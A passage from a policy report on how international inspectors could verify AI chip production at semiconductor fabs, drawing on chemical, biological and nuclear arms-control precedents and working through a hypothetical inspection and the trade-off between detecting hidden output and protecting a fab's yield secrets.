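The disagreement is hard to resolve from the results alone. Each government judged its own trial, and the governments that favoured the protocol mostly reported success. Even if those reports are accurate, 12 visits without a serious leak are consistent with leaks on up to 22 percent of visits, at 95 percent confidence. None of the sources describes a test like Monsanto's, in which an engineer on the inspection team tried to steal as much as he could. Both sides might have learned more from a test of that kind at a vaccine plant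 than from another dozen ordinary visits.

PhRMA declined an invitation to testify at a congressional subcommittee's hearing on the protocol in September 2000, according to the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001). Susan Koch, a Pentagon official, told the subcommittee that there had been some 270 inspections and other visits to Defense Department sites under the chemical treaty since 1997. As far as the department knew, none had revealed sensitive information. This is encouraging for military secrets, but about 160 of the visits were rotations of monitors at plants that were destroying old weapons, and such plants have few commercial secrets.

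#### The American rejection

By July 2001 the chairman of the talks had produced a compromise text. More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part spoke in favour of using it as the basis for an agreement, according to *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001). On 25 July the United States told them that it could not support the text "even with changes", and the talks collapsed. Donald Mahley, the chief US negotiator, said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

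Besides the concern about trade secrets, the American statement argued that visits would not produce useful information, because almost any biological facility of some size could do weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, so no list of them could be complete. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret research on defending against biological weapons and did not want inspectors near it. The US government also feared that the protocol would weaken export controls.

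The drug industry was therefore only partly responsible for the protocol's failure. Its lobbying helped to weaken the draft, which made the draft easier to reject. Rosenberg complains that American negotiators insisted on gaps in the declarations, a ban on sampling during visits and the host's control of access, and that American officials then objected that the protocol would not catch cheats.

The same could happen with chips. If chipmakers won the right to declare output in broad ranges and to close any room to inspectors, opponents of the agreement could accurately say that it would not detect an extra 100,000 accelerators. Each concession might make sense to the negotiators, but together they might produce an inspection system that nobody thought worth having.

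#### The reply from supporters

Supporters answered that managed access would have been enough. Rosenberg points out that the draft was less intrusive than the chemical treaty, which the United States had already accepted and which covers many of the same plants. Declarations would have contained no confidential information, and most drug factories would not have had to declare anything. The Food and Drug Administration also inspects American drug plants, and its inspectors can examine far more than the protocol's teams could have.

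That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Food and Drug Administration is part of the company's own government, and a company that refuses its inspectors cannot sell its drugs. An inspection team under the protocol might have included officials from a country whose firms copied American medicines. Chipmakers could likewise distinguish the auditors they admit now from international inspectors.

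Pearson and colleagues disputed the American numbers. The draft required states to declare only the most relevant facilities, and surveys suggested there were 30 to 50 such facilities in Canada, about 40 in Italy and 50 in the five Nordic countries together. They also accused the United States of comparing the protocol with perfect verification, when the alternative was a convention with no verification.

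Some of the industry's own scientists disagreed with its lobbyists. Smithson convened groups of senior people from drug and biotechnology companies, who thought skilled inspectors could usually tell a legitimate plant from a disguised weapons plant without learning trade secrets. They gave the 2001 draft a D because it allowed too few inspectors and too short a tour. They wanted a tougher inspection than the one their trade association had opposed. More than a dozen of them, sponsored by the Washington research institute CSIS, drew up detailed plans for trial inspections, but the US government had not carried them out by 2011.

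Engineers in chipmaking might disagree with their employers in the same way. Those who have spent their careers admitting auditors and suppliers may know better than the company's lawyers what a visitor can learn. They would be worth consulting before the industry settles on a public position.

The protocol never recovered. In 2009 the Obama administration also declined to reopen the talks, but it cited the difficulty of verification and did not mention trade secrets. In October 2025 a group of member states was still discussing ways to strengthen the convention, including a possible organisation to support it (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard to avoid concluding that two decades have been wasted.

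### Which industry chipmakers resemble

| | Uranium enrichment | Drugs and biotechnology | Leading-edge chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites that matter | A few dozen at most | Tens per European country under the draft; thousands in the United States by its own estimate | A few dozen |
| What inspectors check | How much uranium, and how enriched | Whether the plant fits its stated purpose | How many chips, and of what type |
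| What a visitor might take | A view of the machines | A trace of a valuable microbe | A yield figure |
| Main owners | Governments, or firms close to them | Private shareholders | Mostly private shareholders |
| Duty to admit international inspectors | Already in place when the procedure was agreed | Never agreed | None |

For inspectors, a fab looks much more like a centrifuge plant. There are few sites, material enters and leaves in countable containers, and inspectors can answer most of their questions without understanding the machines. The main technical difference is that fabs keep their yield secret, and enrichment plants have no equivalent secret. Urenco can let inspectors weigh every cylinder without revealing its rotor design.

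The politics of inspecting chip fabs look more like the drug industry's than Urenco's. The leading chip designers are private American companies with great influence in Washington, and chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea are central to their countries' economies. The Dutch, British and German governments had helped to create Urenco, and they had already promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or related agreements to put civilian uranium under inspection. When Urenco's plant at Almelo turned inspectors away, the argument was therefore about how they would get in, while the drug companies could still argue about whether inspectors should come at all.

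That difference probably mattered more than the nature of the secrets. Losing a centrifuge design was at least as dangerous as losing a strain of bacteria, yet the owners of the designs admitted inspectors once they had no acceptable way to refuse. This is weak evidence, because there are only two cases and microbes are harder to protect than pipes. But it suggests that governments should agree on the duty to admit inspectors before they negotiate with firms over curtains and inspection routes.

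Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. A possible starting point for chipmaking is the audits of smart-card fabs, which already check accounts chip by chip. If TSMC or Samsung allowed a similar audit of one AI product, by an evaluator it had helped choose, governments could find out whether the accounts were good enough to support a treaty, and the company could see what the evaluator had learned before it had to admit one it had not chosen.

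## What proposals for fab inspections ask for

Researchers at universities, think tanks and campaign groups wrote the main proposals for inspecting fabs, usually as a small part of a larger plan for controlling AI. They borrowed most of their methods from nuclear and chemical inspections, and no international team has tried those methods in a working fab. The proposals give some detail on what inspectors should look for, but much less on how a fab would protect its process secrets.

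### Inspectors inside the fab

In the proposal Wasil and colleagues published in 2024, inspectors would look for extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which show that a fab can make the most advanced chips. They would estimate the fab's maximum output of chips from the number of machines or the building's floor area. They would also sample chips, possibly halfway through production, to check for any features the agreement required. The paper cites OPCW inspections as a precedent. It suggests that inspectors could monitor a fab continuously, but it sets no schedule for visits.

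Counting lithography machines is a sensible start, because they are hard to hide and their number reveals little about the process. But the count gives only a loose upper limit on output, and an inspector who knew only that limit could not enforce a cap. Suppose a fab has 20 of these machines, each can print 150 wafer layers an hour, and every wafer needs 20 such layers. Running nonstop, the fab could finish 108,000 wafers in a 30-day month. If the machines ran three-quarters of the time, it would finish 81,000. The 27,000-wafer difference is enough for about a million working AI chips, at 60 chips per wafer and a yield of 65 percent.

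Baker had sketched a more thorough system in 2023, as a hypothetical and not as a policy suggestion. The fab would report its AI chips and its chipmaking machines. Instruments on the machines or their power supply would record production. Inspectors would compare the building with its floor plans to find hidden rooms, search for undeclared machines, and monitor purchases of materials. They would often come at short notice and at random times, and other staff would watch the gates continuously.

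Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a serious attempt to use many AI chips at undeclared locations, including checks at data centres and tips from insiders. He thinks some of these layers could detect at least 90 percent of violations, a judgement he bases on the nuclear record because nobody has measured detection rates in a fab. Five layers that each missed half of all violations would together miss about 3 percent if they failed independently, but a fab that could falsify its production records might defeat several layers at once.

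In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking every new AI chip from the fab to the data center. They note that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips. Their tools for fabs include inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, which they rate as highly feasible in less than a year.

That rating assumes that governments already want the inspections. Scher and Thiergart imagine worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that the cheats would be states willing to spend billions of dollars to evade detection. Cameras and an inventory could be ready within a year, but it is much less clear that they would stop such a state.

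### Checking what is inside the chips

If an agreement required every AI chip to carry a circuit that reports its location, inspectors would not have to test them all. Baker gives a formula for random sampling, which for a single round of tests becomes

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

where *N* is the number of chips, *M* is the number that break the rule, and *n* is the number inspectors must test to have a chance *p* of finding at least one. If a fab made a million AI chips and left the circuit out of 10,000, inspectors would need to test only about 230 to have a 90 percent chance of finding one. But they could draw the sample only from chips they knew about.

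A circuit can also be present but sabotaged. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could add a hidden weakness during production, so they suggest that countries may have to examine each other's chip designs as well as test finished chips. This would put at risk both the foundry's secrets and those of customers such as Nvidia. Baker considers inspecting the chipmaking machines instead, but expects that to be more disruptive and possibly worse for secrecy.

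*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes working with chipmakers to make sure that new chips do not come from banned research. Inspectors could study the designs or have an independent laboratory take finished chips apart. The laboratory could buy the chips on the open market, so nobody would have to enter a fab. Taking purchased chips apart seems a better first step than a fab inspection for checking their features.

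### Watching only the gate

Inspectors could also stay outside and check what goes in and out. The precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recall in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules company plant in Utah.

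The inspectors could not enter the factories. Anything large enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate, and the factory had to announce its departure in advance. According to Baker, the inspectors at the gate looked at each load, measured or weighed it, and X-rayed it if necessary. The rest of the perimeter had either a fence with sensors or cameras with motion detectors.

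Chipmakers would have good reason to prefer this arrangement, because inspectors at the gate would never see a recipe or a machine setting. If the wafers left whole, with the good and bad chips still on them, the inspectors would not learn the yield either. Someone could still work it out later by comparing the gate count with the number of working chips at the packaging plant.

Chips leaving a fab would be harder to monitor than missiles leaving a factory because they are so small. A bare AI chip of 8 square centimetres weighs about a gram and a half, so an employee could carry out 100 of them in a pocket. The inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore anything too small to hold a missile, but inspectors at a fab would have to search thousands of workers at every change of shift. They could more easily monitor what enters the fab, because a new extreme-ultraviolet machine is about the size of a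 bus and would be hard to bring in unnoticed.

Gate inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from other chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the missile plants as a precedent but concedes that inspectors can tell little about a chip's function from its outward appearance. It suggests recognising current AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. But packaging plants add the memory, so inspectors could not use it to identify AI chips on a wafer leaving a logic fab.

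At the fab, inspectors might look at the grid of chips on each wafer, since AI processors are usually much larger than phone processors. A deliberately blurred photograph would probably show the grid without revealing the circuits. There is a precedent in the New START nuclear treaty, where, according to Baker, the inspected side put soft covers over a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

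Guarding gates also takes many people. Thirty inspectors at each of 50 fabs and packaging plants would total 1,500, while the OPCW has about 100. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, so pay alone would come to $120 million to $195 million a year. It would make more sense to guard only the most important plants. Scher and colleagues estimate that two or three plants supported the TSMC process behind most AI chips in 2025.

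### A draft treaty that keeps little from Washington or Beijing

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a full agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of AI systems much smarter than humans. A technical body would monitor the making of processors and high-bandwidth memory, as well as later testing, packaging and assembly. Production would stop wherever the body could not track AI chips. The two governments could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

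The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet, so it does not specify how often inspectors would visit a fab or what equipment they would bring. The technical body must take precautions to protect commercial secrets, but it must also give all its information to the United States and China, and it "does not filter or withhold". If inspectors recorded the yield of a fab in Taiwan or South Korea, the body would have to share it with the US and Chinese governments.

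Another article restricts research that would advance AI chip fabrication. This restriction could make stolen secrets more valuable. A stolen recipe normally loses value as the leading firms move to better processes, but if those firms had to stop improving, a rival could use it to catch up and stay level. The draft's controls on sales of chipmaking machines would make that harder, since a recipe is of little use without the machines.

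The draft would also allow up to 20 short-notice inspections of suspected sites a year in each country. The governing council would have to approve each one by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own fabs, which no single country can do under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that a fab stays under a production limit or makes only authorised designs. It also lists the cruder option of shutting the fab and confirming through satellite images and electricity readings that it stays shut. This would expose almost no secrets. But most leading-edge wafers still go into phones, computers and other products, so closing a logic fab would stop production of far more than AI chips. Closure would suit a plant that makes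 only AI components, or one whose owner refuses inspectors.

### Which plans include fab inspections

Koopmanschap and Barten marked three of eight proposals as including fab inspections: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues (2025). Six of the eight would track chip production in some way. Only two would cap it, the draft by Scher and colleagues and a proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten marked neither as including fab inspections. The draft does call for monitoring at fabs, so the gap partly reflects how they classified the proposals. Still, the two proposals with caps most need an exact count of chips, and they don't spell out how inspectors would get it.

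*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the five without a mark. It focuses on how data centres use their chips and describes six largely independent ways to check this: security features in the chips, two kinds of monitoring equipment outside them, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If these worked, governments could worry less about the exact output of each fab. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that an untrusted supplier could compromise the features built into a chip, which is a reason to look at how the chip was made.

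Even perfect fab inspections would cover only new chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. An agreement would need another way to find those chips, and a state with a large hidden stock would have less need to cheat at its fabs.

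### The Uppsala case for a new inspectorate

In a study published in June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a treaty database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to examine 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the countries inspected each other 95 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international organisation supplied the inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties. International organisations also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

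One proposal is for a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry. It would rely mainly on continuous data on such things as electricity use and chip exports. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong or a member asked, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

The counts record what negotiators chose but don't measure how well it worked. The paper's practical argument is that hundreds of countries cannot easily arrange to inspect one another. That holds for the OPCW's 193 members, who would have 37,056 possible pairings of inspector and host, but five countries with important fabs would have only 20. The better argument for a new organisation on chips, which the paper also makes, is that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

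The proposals also call for unusual data to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This is attractive because no state has ever demanded such an inspection under the chemical treaty, but it requires good data. If chip records matched as badly as the OPCW's records of chemical shipments, false alarms would be constant and inspectors would soon learn to ignore them.

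#### Dual use

The paper gives three reasons why the comparison between arms control and AI falters, all of them about AI in general. One is that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than testing for a substance.

This is a smaller problem in a fab, because an inspector would count chips that met a definition and would not need to know how anyone later used them. The OPCW already inspects plants that make dual-use chemicals such as phosgene. The negotiators who wrote the definition would have to make the hard judgement. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, and a fab could design products to fall just outside the agreement's definition.

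#### Pay and recruitment

The second reason is that senior engineers who build the leading AI systems may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, far more than an inspector does. The authors add that the OPCW drives away experienced people by limiting their service to seven years.

A fab inspectorate would need people who understand chip production rather than those engineers, who usually earn much more. It would also need auditors who can trace wafers through a set of accounts. The pool of candidates is large enough in principle. Scher and colleagues count nearly 900,000 employees at ten big chip and hardware companies, though they think only a few thousand people may be crucial to research.

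The seven-year limit on inspectors' service would do more harm at fabs than low pay, because people who had seen several rival fabs would regularly return to the job market. Banning them from working for chipmakers for three years after they leave would reduce the risk, but few engineers would accept a ban without compensation. Paying them $130,000 a year during the ban would add about $56,000 to the cost of each year of service. Fifty inspectors would then cost about $9.3 million a year, which is affordable. Dropping the limit and hiring engineers near the end of their careers, who have less to gain from a rival's job offer, would be simpler.

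#### Speed of change

The chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore expect that an AI agreement would have to revise its inspection rules continuously.

This is partly true for fabs. The basic procedure of counting wafers in and out would work for many new generations of chips, but the definition of an AI chip and a cap on the number of chips would become outdated. If each new chip did twice the work of the old one, a fixed cap would allow twice as much computing power. Elsewhere in their draft, Scher and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring clusters of chips against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and a production cap could use the same unit. They also note that the chemical treaty lets members make technical changes more easily than full amendments, and a chip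 agreement would need technical changes often.

### How much the authors say about process secrets

The Uppsala study's three reasons do not include trade secrets, though a chipmaker might give that reason first. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors limited access, but their example is about hiding what an AI developer is training. Baker and colleagues define confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code. Koopmanschap and Barten leave commercial objections out of their analysis.

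Baker's earlier report acknowledges that inspections could raise secrecy concerns about chipmaking machines, and it lists precautions from nuclear inspections that a fab could copy. Escorts stay with the inspectors throughout the visit, the host checks their equipment, and cameras record without sending live pictures abroad. These precautions would help protect recipes and machine settings, but they would not hide the yield from inspectors who had to count working chips. None of the remarks on secrecy described here addresses that problem.

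Governments are still far from having to settle it. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) described international proposals to control computing power as still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Chipmakers would probably be reluctant to share customer information with inspectors. When the US government requested data in 2021, TSMC and the Korean memory makers withheld details about their customers.

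## A worked example of a fab inspection

No inspectorate has written rules for a chip fab, so the fab in this example, its output, the inspectors' powers and every step of their visit are invented. Only the figures credited to a source are real.

The fab in this example makes only AI chips. It starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 chips, then tests the chips itself and ships 420,000 good ones a month. Its size is plausible, since Wccftech's *TSMC crosses 90% 2nm yields, Arizona US plant close to 100% capacity* cites an industry insider's estimate that TSMC's Arizona plant makes 15,000 wafers a month and will soon reach 24,000. The country has accepted a limit on AI chips, so its government declares the fab's monthly output. Inspectors check the declaration under rules copied from those for Schedule 2 chemicals, because the rules for Schedule 3 plants and OCPFs allow declarations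 in broad ranges.

### Chemical tools and their fab counterparts

| Chemical tool | Hypothetical fab counterpart | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared tonnage | Declared wafer starts | How much silicon entered the line | How many chips work |
| Plant records | Production logs for each batch of wafers | Dates, machines used and wafers lost | A batch logged as another product |
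| Mass balance | Wafer balance | Wafers that left the line without a record | Good chips written off as scrap |
| Sampling | Taking a finished chip apart | What the chip is and whether it has the required circuits | How many more like it exist |
| Covered equipment | Masked screens on the machines | Which batch a machine is working on | The recipe, and anything else behind the mask |
| Utility reports | Electricity and water bills | Whether the fab is running or idle | Which product it is making |

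Plant records would be the easiest tool to transfer to a fab. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* advises Schedule 2 plants to explain how an operator's entries reach the company database. It also advises them to arrange their files so that inspectors can get quickly from the yearly total to the sheet for a single batch. A fab's tracking system already links each batch to the machines that worked on it.

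The wafer balance for a month would be:

*wafers on the line at the start + wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + wafers on the line at the end*

If the fab starts 10,000 wafers a month and each takes three months to finish, about 30,000 are on the line at any time. In a normal month the fab might ship the chips from 9,700 wafers and scrap 300 that broke or were defective, which keeps the number on the line at 30,000. If inspectors found only 29,900, the fab would have to explain 100 missing wafers, or about 4,200 good chips.

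An inspectorate could take a chip apart to check that a declared product was what the fab said it was. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* describes one such analysis, in which the company took a B200 package from a server, identified the processor inside and mapped its layout. But even a perfect analysis of one chip would not show whether the fab had made a thousand or a million of them.

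Utility bills are weaker evidence at a fab than at a chemical plant. According to BIS, spot checks of production logs, maintenance records and utility reports should be enough to confirm that an OCPF's output is within its declared range. A fab uses about the same amount of power to make phone processors as to make AI chips, so its bills would be useful mainly for checking a claim that it had shut down.

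### The hypothetical visit

The government receives 48 hours' notice. The fab immediately saves an unalterable copy of its wafer ledger, much as centrifuge plants do with their electronic mailboxes. Staff mask the machine screens so that they show only the machine number, the batch number and the time. At the briefing, managers list their secrets: the recipes, the yield and the layout of the customer's chip.

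Wafers travel between machines in closed carriers that hold 25 each, so 30,000 wafers fill 1,200 carriers. During the tour, the inspectors choose 20 carriers at random. Staff place each carrier on a machine that reads the serial number engraved on each wafer inside, and the inspectors look up those numbers in the saved ledger.

Suppose the fab has been secretly starting 2,000 extra wafers a month. It would then have 6,000 undeclared wafers on the line, in 240 of 1,440 carriers. The chance that 20 random carriers include at least one of them is

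1 − (5/6)²⁰ ≈ 97%

If only 100 undeclared wafers were on the line, they would fill four carriers, and the chance of inspectors finding any of them would be about 6 percent. Random checks of carriers would therefore probably miss a small operation, though they would be good at catching a large one. They would fail altogether if the fab kept the extra carriers in a room the inspectors did not know about, or if it recorded the wafers in the ledger as phone processors and nobody looked at the pattern on them.

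For this check, the inspectors need only the ledger entries for the carriers they picked. But if they see about 1,200 carriers and know that a wafer takes three months, they can still calculate that the fab starts roughly 10,000 wafers a month. Withholding that figure from the declaration therefore does little to keep it secret from them.

### How two counts reveal the yield

The inspectors have confirmed 10,000 wafer starts and 420,000 good chips, so they know the yield:

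*yield* = 420,000 / (10,000 × 60) = 70%

A rival can find out the number of chips per wafer by buying one chip and measuring it. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and a chip of area *A* is

*chips per wafer* ≈ π*d*²/4*A* − π*d*/√(2*A*)

*A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) gives 72 chips per 300-millimetre wafer for Nvidia's H100, and a total area that works out to 814 square millimetres per chip. The approximation gives about 63 chips of that size, so 72 may be too high. Using 63 instead of 72 changes the calculated yield considerably.

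| Chips per wafer | Yield with exactly 10,000 starts | Yield if starts are between 8,000 and 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (assumed) | 70% | 58–88% |
| 63 (approximation for an H100) | 67% | 56–83% |
| 72 (published figure for an H100) | 58% | 49–73% |

The number of chips that fail doesn't affect how many good chips a cheat could hide. In every row, the fab gets 420,000 good chips from 10,000 wafers, an average of 42 per wafer, so an extra 2,000 wafers would produce 84,000 good chips.

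#### Timing

The calculation also assumes steady production. If the fab were increasing its starts by 5 percent a month, the chips leaving this month would come from about 8,640 wafers started three months ago, not the 10,000 started now. Dividing this month's good chips by this month's starts would give a yield of 60 percent instead of 70. An inspector who didn't match chips to the wafers they came from could wrongly accuse the fab of hiding a seventh of its output.

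#### What counts as a good chip

"Good" has no fixed meaning for a large AI chip. According to *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026), the H100's design has 144 processing units, but the version sold for large servers uses 132. Nvidia can therefore sell a chip in which several units do not work. The paper gives a standard formula for the share of chips with no defects at all:

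*Y* = (*α* / (*α* + *λ*))*^α*

where *λ* is the average number of defects per chip and *α* describes how unevenly the defects are spread. A chip near the largest printable size would have about 1.05 defects on average at the paper's example defect density. With *α* set at 3, only 41 percent of chips would be flawless. A fab could truthfully report that yield, or a much higher one that included chips with a few dead units.

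A fab could exploit this to hide chips. Tom's Hardware's *Spitballing Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU die manufacturing costs* estimates that a wafer of the large graphics processors used in that card has 47 flawless chips and 21 with some defect, and notes that some of the defective ones are still usable. If a fab with 10,000 wafer starts a month recorded all 21 as scrap and every one was usable, it could sell 210,000 undeclared chips a month without creating any discrepancy in the wafer balance.

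The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues closes this gap by counting a broken AI chip as a working one until the inspectorate has certified its destruction. In the invented fab, inspectors would have to certify the destruction of 180,000 rejects a month, and they would therefore learn the fab's yield, which is 420,000 good chips out of 600,000.

### What a range would hide

The chemical treaty lets many plants declare their output as a range, and a chipmaker would probably ask to do the same. The table shows what different ranges would mean for the invented fab if it needed 10,000 wafers to make its declared chips and secretly used the rest of the range.

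| Declared wafer starts | Yield that a rival could calculate | Extra wafers within the range | Undeclared good chips a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10,000 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| 9,500–10,500 | 67–74% | 500 | 21,000 |
| 9,000–11,000 | 64–78% | 1,000 | 42,000 |
| 8,000–12,000 | 58–88% | 2,000 | 84,000 |
| 5,000–15,000 | 47–100% | 5,000 | 210,000 |

The fab could do even better with a high yield. If it needed only 8,000 wafers to make its declared 420,000 chips, it could run another 4,000 and stay within the range of 8,000 to 12,000. In general, a fab that declares *G* good chips and a range from *L* to *U* wafers can hide up to

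*G* × (*U*/*L* − 1)

good chips, which is 210,000 in this case, or half as many again as it declared. The treaty's range for an OCPF of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes has a ratio of ten to one, which would let a fab hide nine times its declared output.

Even 84,000 chips a month would be a serious violation. Scher and colleagues would ban keeping any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. If the invented fab's chips matched the H100, one missing wafer would hold more than twice that many. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach its limit on the size of an AI training run. A cluster of 84,000 would take less than four hours at the same efficiency, and probably not much more than a day at a tenth of that efficiency.

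#### What rivals already know

The case for ranges depends on how much competitors would learn from them beyond what they can already guess. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85 percent for chips made on advanced processes, with larger chips at the lower end. It uses 40 to 70 percent for the two processors in an Nvidia B200, with 60 percent as the most likely value. A rival would learn almost nothing new from a declaration that put the invented fab's yield between 58 and 88 percent. A range narrow enough for inspectors to catch serious cheating would reveal more than the public estimates, so the fab would object to it.

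Outsiders can also estimate wafer starts without the declaration. For SMIC, China's leading foundry, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes a CSIS report in which industry sources gave SMIC's target as 50,000. Those figures are fairly close, but yield estimates differ more. CSIS used 20 percent, while Mizuho Securities put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 30 percent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). Mizuho's figure would mean about 50 percent more chips from the same number of wafers.

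If a government published an exact count of good chips, it could reveal much about the yield, even if it kept wafer starts vague. Suppose a rival could estimate the invented fab's starts to within 10 percent from its machines and floor area. The rival could then use the figure of 420,000 good chips to narrow the yield to between 64 and 78 percent, whatever range the fab had declared. This would be harder in a fab with several products, because the rival would also have to guess how many of the wafers carried that chip.

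Ranges can also reveal how many wafers a fab starts when it moves from one range to the next. If the ranges ran from 8,000 to 12,000 and from 12,000 to 16,000, a rival that saw a growing fab change ranges would know that it had started about 12,000 wafers that month. If the fab shipped 504,000 good chips that month, the rival would also know that its yield was about 70 percent. Overlapping the ranges or giving a fab a year before it had to change its range would help, but either would make cheating easier.

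### Ways to count without revealing the yield

#### Counting wafers at the exit

If the fab shipped its wafers untested, as foundries often do, inspectors could count them at the exit without learning the recipes or the yield.

The inspectors would still not know how many chips the country had made. The same 10,000 wafers would carry 420,000 good chips at a yield of 70 percent and 540,000 at 90 percent. A limit on wafers would therefore let a fab make 120,000 more good chips a month by improving its process. Exit counts would also miss loose chips that workers carried out in their pockets.

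#### Counting accelerators at packaging

A packaging plant turns the good chips into finished accelerators, so inspectors there could count the product the agreement is meant to limit. They would not need to know how many wafers the fab had started. As long as no office held both the wafer count and the accelerator count, the fab's yield would stay secret.

Packaging has its own yield, though, which Epoch AI estimates at between 65 and 95 percent for the B200, a package that joins two processors. If the invented fab's 420,000 chips a month went into such packages, the plant could assemble 210,000, of which between 136,500 and 199,500 would work. A plant that achieved the higher yield but reported the lower one could hide 63,000 working accelerators a month by listing them as failures. To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch all the reported failures being destroyed, which would reveal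 the packaging yield to them.

Chips can also sit for a long time before anyone packages them. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* cites officials who told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to order and obtain more than two million processors from TSMC. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis estimated the stockpile at more than 2.9 million and said Huawei was using it to make accelerators in 2024 and 2025. An inspector who counted chips only at packaging would have seen nothing unusual while the stockpile grew, even though two million chips is nearly five months of the invented fab's output.

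Koopmanschap and Barten add that chips become easier to divert in transit as the number needed for a violation falls. Some AI chips also avoid this kind of packaging. Cerebras, an American company, makes a single chip from an entire wafer and mounts it directly on a circuit board, so inspectors at a packaging plant would never see it.

#### Sealed counters

A sealed counter would take in all the figures and show the inspectors only whether they agreed. Sensors would record wafers entering the line, good chips leaving it and rejects going into a shredder. At the end of the month the device would check, after allowing for unfinished and scrapped wafers, whether

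*wafers finished × 60 = good chips + destroyed chips*

and whether the good chips matched the declared 420,000. It would then show a green light for a match or a red one for a mismatch. The number of wafers and the number of rejects would never leave the box.

There is a nuclear precedent from the late 1990s, when American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on instruments that could check plutonium from dismantled weapons and display only a pass or a fail, because the measurements were secret. The IAEA also has plenty of experience leaving equipment in facilities it doesn't own. Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 other sensors and over 23,000 seals.

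The hard part is getting both sides to trust the device. The fab's operator would worry that it was secretly recording the yield, and the inspectors would worry that the operator had rigged it to falsely show compliance. A partial solution is to build several identical devices and let each side take apart a random sample before they install the rest. But even a device that works as intended can count only what passes its sensors, so inspectors would still have to look for routes that bypass them.

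The questions must also stay fixed. If inspectors could ask whether the yield was above 73 percent, then above 65, and so on, each answer would halve the range of possible yields. Five questions would narrow a range of 30 percentage points to less than one.

The device would also need some tolerance for broken wafers and sensor errors. If it ignored differences of up to half a percent, the fab could divert 50 wafers a month, or about 25,000 good chips a year. A yearly check with a smaller percentage tolerance would catch much of this, because steady theft adds up over the year while accidental errors tend to cancel out.

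If the light turned red, finding out why would mean looking at the figures that the box was built to hide. A faulty sensor could therefore expose an honest fab's secret, so the fab would want an agreed procedure for repeating the count before anyone opened the box.

#### A trusted auditor

The simplest arrangement would let one small team of auditors see everything and report only whether the declaration was true. This would need no new equipment, and the auditors could investigate a mismatch without telling governments the yield.

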